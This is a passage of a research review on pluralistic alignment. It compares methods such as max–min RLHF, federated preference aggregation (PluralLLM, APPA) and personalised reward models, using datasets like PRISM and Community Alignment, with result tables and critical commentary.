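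The method starts with two or more reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats the process, so the groups don't have to be known in advance. In a test with two simulated groups, the method had assigned every rater to the right group after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters with different preferences, and Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the chatbot. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot to the original when judging by each group's standards.

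| Group sizes in the training data | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Chatbot win rate, majority | Chatbot win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max–min method | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority had occurred by the time the majority was twice its size. At that ratio, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. Making the majority even larger did not help the majority.

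The max–min result is promising but less decisive than it looks. Its training data was split equally between the two groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row, which it beats by 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other. The test used 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Who the raters are and what they can choose

A developer can protect only groups that appear in the data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, to widen the range of people who judge chatbots. These participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. Each score links to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can divide the data by age, religion, country or stated values. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses this feature to study personalised fine-tuning.

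PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. Everyone in it speaks English and found the study through an online work platform, and the participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match the census in age, gender and ethnicity. But together they make up about 40 per cent of the dataset, which is meant to cover the world.

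Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The raters also chose their own topics, and different groups favoured somewhat different ones. Splitting the data by group would therefore also change the mix of topics, so two models might differ partly because their raters asked about different things.

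Recruiting more varied raters does not help if all the answers they see express the same values. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. For most requests, the researchers had written or selected answers that differed along one of two World Values Survey dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security ("survival") to valuing personal autonomy ("self-expression").

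Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of the two dimensions. The 21 language models tested were far more alike. In English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The bias was milder in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

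Developers usually collect preferences by sampling up to four answers from a model and asking people to choose. In Zhang and colleagues' test, such a set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, on average, and one that favoured survival values 30 per cent of the time. Someone with traditional values could therefore express them in at most about one comparison in seven. In the rest, that person would have to choose by style or accuracy, and might well make the same choices as a secular rater. If so, splitting the data by group would produce two shards with nearly the same labels, and the models trained on them would learn nearly the same values.

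This resembles the small "value gap" that Bhatia and colleagues found in popular preference datasets, where the two answers seldom took different sides. Zhang and colleagues tested the consequence by trying to steer models towards each of the four values with prompts, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All four methods worked poorly when the answers came from PRISM, even though it draws on 21 models.

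The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60 per cent of sets and survival answers in 53 per cent, and all four training methods worked much better. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. They measured the improvement on only two dimensions, and people also disagree about much else.

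### Predicting a group's preferences without sharing its data

Some groups cannot or will not share their judgements. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses federated averaging to train a small model that predicts how a group would answer a new survey question, given its answers to a few others. The data comes from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys.

The input includes the group's earlier answers, which partly reveal the group's identity, so one set of weights can give different predictions for different groups. A reward model that takes only the question and the answer as input cannot do this.

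Srewa and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the groups and tested on the rest. The federated version scored about 4 per cent higher than one trained on pooled data and treated groups about equally well. It also reached its final loss in 634 rounds instead of 1,180, which they describe as 46 per cent faster. But each worker made six passes over its data per round, while the pooled version made one, so the federated version did not necessarily need less computation.

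### Combining the groups' rewards

PluralLLM can supply the rewards for training a chatbot. A server generates answers, each group's predictor scores them, and only the scores go back to the server. The server then has to turn many scores into one reward. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compare several ways to do this, building on a formula with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

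$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\alpha} \log\left( \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i} \right) & \alpha \ne 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i & \alpha = 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer gets rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 from three groups. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the average, 0.7. At $\alpha = -10$ it is 0.41, close to the least satisfied group's reward, and at $\alpha = 10$ it is 0.86, close to the reward from the two most satisfied groups. As $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$ or $\infty$, the result approaches the minimum or maximum reward.

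Their own method gives each group a separate $\alpha_g$, which depends on how well training has served that group so far. If $h_g$ is the group's past score, then

$$\text{Agg}(r) = \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g} \right), \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}.$$

A group whose past score is 0.2 lower than another's gets an $\alpha$ about 7.4 times as large. Because the $\alpha$ values are small and positive, the formula behaves much like a weighted average that favours groups with lower past scores. When the groups' rewards are similar, the server uses a plain average.

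The researchers treated each country in the Pew data as a client and trained a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. The survey has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. In one task, the model had to rank the possible answers as a typical group would. Its score was the share of positions it got right, with more credit for those near the top. (The researchers call this a Borda score, but it is not the Borda count described above.)

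| Way of combining rewards | Fairness index | Average score | Score for the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training (SFT only) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weighting had the best average and the highest fairness index, but the worst-served country did slightly better with a plain average. The paper's discussion lists 0.61 as the adaptive method's worst-country score, but in the results table that is its average score. Oddly, the worst-served country did worse when the model was trained on the minimum reward than when it was trained on the average. This may be because the minimum discards most of the groups' feedback at each step, so the model learns less overall.

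In the other task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer. The average, minimum and adaptive methods performed almost equally well, with an average error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06 on the measure used for training. Using the maximum lowered the average error to 0.03 but raised the worst-country error to 0.07.

The fairness index is the average of $1/(1 + \text{CoV}^2)$ over the questions, where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. It is easy to misread because it can be high even when some or all groups are badly served. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.86, and equally low rewards for every group give a perfect 1. The score for the worst-served group is more informative.

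#### APPA

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) got better results with a later version of the method, which smooths each group's past score over time and uses adaptive weights for more of the training. They tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, first on countries and then on American groups defined by features such as religion, income and party.

On the country data, APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three models in both tasks. When predicting shares of answers with Gemma, for example, it scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the lowest-scoring country. Across all the experiments, it raised the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with plain averaging.

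There were exceptions among the American groups. The smallest model predicted shares of answers better on average when it trained on the minimum reward than when it trained with APPA (0.823 against 0.780). In the ranking task, the Llama model's worst-served group scored slightly higher with the minimum than with APPA (0.294 against 0.285), although the average score was much lower with the minimum.

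These results measure how well a model summarises opinions, and the model gives the same predictions for every group. With Gemma, APPA scored 0.88 to 0.89 for each of the eight countries shown separately, including Nigeria, Germany and India. That would be impossible if their answers were as opposed as those in the 70/30 example. Srewa and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier comparison that the Pew data may be unusually easy to reconcile. The target answers are also PluralLLM's predictions, not the survey results. The scores don't show that a chatbot would give Nigerian and German users equally suitable advice, or that it would refuse the right requests.

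The average counts each country once, whatever its population, so a developer could increase a region's influence by dividing it into more groups. A group could also gain weight by reporting low satisfaction. With the formula above, lowering all its reported rewards by 0.2 would eventually multiply its $\alpha$ by about seven. This would be hard to detect from a server that never receives the original judgements.

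### One starting point for many personal models

A developer can train a shared reward model and let each person fine-tune a copy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, compare several starting points for that fine-tuning. They simulated 40 people in four groups, one for each combination of preferring elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. In the unbalanced version, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 people each and the other two had five each.

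The table shows how often the reward model predicted a person's choices before and after ten steps of fine-tuning on that person's data.

| Shared training | Balanced, before | Balanced, after | Unbalanced, before | Unbalanced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| One model per true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
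| Federated averaging, equal sampling of groups | – | – | 55.0% | 92.4% |

The federated model for balanced groups started no better than chance, but after ten steps it beat models trained only on data from people who agreed with one another. Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing a reward model's task into detecting what distinguishes two answers, such as their difficulty, and predicting which one the person prefers. Everyone's data teaches the first skill. The groups' preferences are opposed, so they cancel when the server averages the weights, leaving a model that can detect the difference but doesn't favor either kind of answer.

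The initial reward gaps support this. They averaged only about 2.4 in the federated model, compared with about 16 in the pooled model, which strongly favored answers that many people disliked. When the groups were unbalanced, the federated model also had large gaps, of about 27, favoring the majority's side, and ten steps were too few to reverse that for the minority.

More training reduced the problem. With 400 rounds instead of 200, ordinary federated averaging reached 90.6 per cent in the unbalanced case after ten local steps. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, which finds the groups from people's choices and then samples them equally, reached 92.4 per cent. It worked almost as well when it found only two or three of the four groups. Kim's doctoral thesis, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (2026), also concludes that one shared starting model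 can beat several when people can fine-tune for long enough.

Real people are harder to predict. The researchers used comparisons of Reddit summaries by 34 human annotators and allowed 240 local steps:

| Shared training | Accuracy, Qwen2 0.5B | Accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 67.7% |
| Pooled data | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Federated averaging | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| FedGD | 64.4% | 72.4% |

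FedGD beat ordinary averaging by only about a point, which could be noise because the main comparison used one seed and 50 test choices per annotator. The advantage of federated over pooled training is larger, at least with Gemma. FedBiscuit, which trains a reward model for each cluster of similar people, scored 57.1 per cent with the smaller Qwen model. Clusters of real annotators are evidently less distinct than groups designed by a researcher.

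#### Inferring what a person wants

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep one reward model but add a short list of numbers that represents each client's preferences, inferred from the client's past choices. With few examples, the model tends to fall back on the same default numbers for everyone, and the personalisation disappears. Their method, FedVPA-GP, counters this by using information from similar clients and by pushing the numbers for different kinds of preference apart.

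Half of the clients had only the helpfulness judgements from HH-RLHF, and the other half had only the harmlessness judgements. GPT-4o then compared the trained Gemma model's answers with those of an untrained copy. The helpful and harmless columns show how often the trained model won on each criterion.

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
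|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit, with one final chatbot | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Simple personalisation | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Personalisation helped on both criteria, but every method did worse when the data was spread over 100 clients, each with a smaller shard. FedVPA-GP's win rates were only 2 to 3 points lower for people who had not taken part in training than for those who had, compared with a drop of 7 to 9 points for simple personalisation. With an 80/20 split in either direction, FedVPA-GP still beat FedBiscuit by at least 12 points on both criteria.

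### One model, group models or personal models

A single shared model can learn from everyone's data and apply the same safety limits to every user. It may also suit more people than the 70/30 example suggests. That example has only two answers, but most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had preferences near the middle, so a balanced answer might satisfy many of them. But pooling lets a majority outvote everyone else. Fair aggregation can reduce this problem, as APPA's results suggest, but it cannot make opposed preferences compatible. If group A wants $x$ and group B wants $y$, a model that gives each answer half the time will disappoint each group half the time.

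Separate models avoid that compromise, and they worked very well in Kim and colleagues' simulation, where everyone in a group agreed. But every country in Zhang and colleagues' survey contained people with opposed values, so minorities within each country would still be outvoted if each country had its own model. Developers can instead group people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, but FedBiscuit's results with real annotators show that this can fail. Smaller groups also have less data, and a model that reflects only one community's views may reinforce divisions between communities.

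Personal models can account for differences within a group, and users can update them as their views change. They are also the most likely to produce answers that match what users already believe. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could create "filter bubbles" and reinforce harmful biases.

There is a more concrete safety risk when a client supplies only judgements about helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the same kind of data, and it preferred the jailbroken response 52 per cent of the time. Koo and colleagues' average harmlessness score does not show how that client's version of the model would handle harmful requests, even though the average seems reassuring.

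Supporters of personalisation can reply that a developer could train safety and accuracy into the shared model, keep some of that training data in every later run, and let users adjust only matters such as tone or how to handle contested moral questions. PRISM's participants similarly agreed about the importance of facts but not about whether an AI should share their values. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that personal models are better when they start from a shared one.

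That combination seems the most promising, but someone still has to decide which preferences are personal and which limits apply to everyone, a question that pooling settles by default. The people who decide may be no more representative than the raters. Developers would also have to test the personal versions for safety after fine-tuning, because a few local steps reversed a reward model's preferences in Kim and colleagues' simulation.
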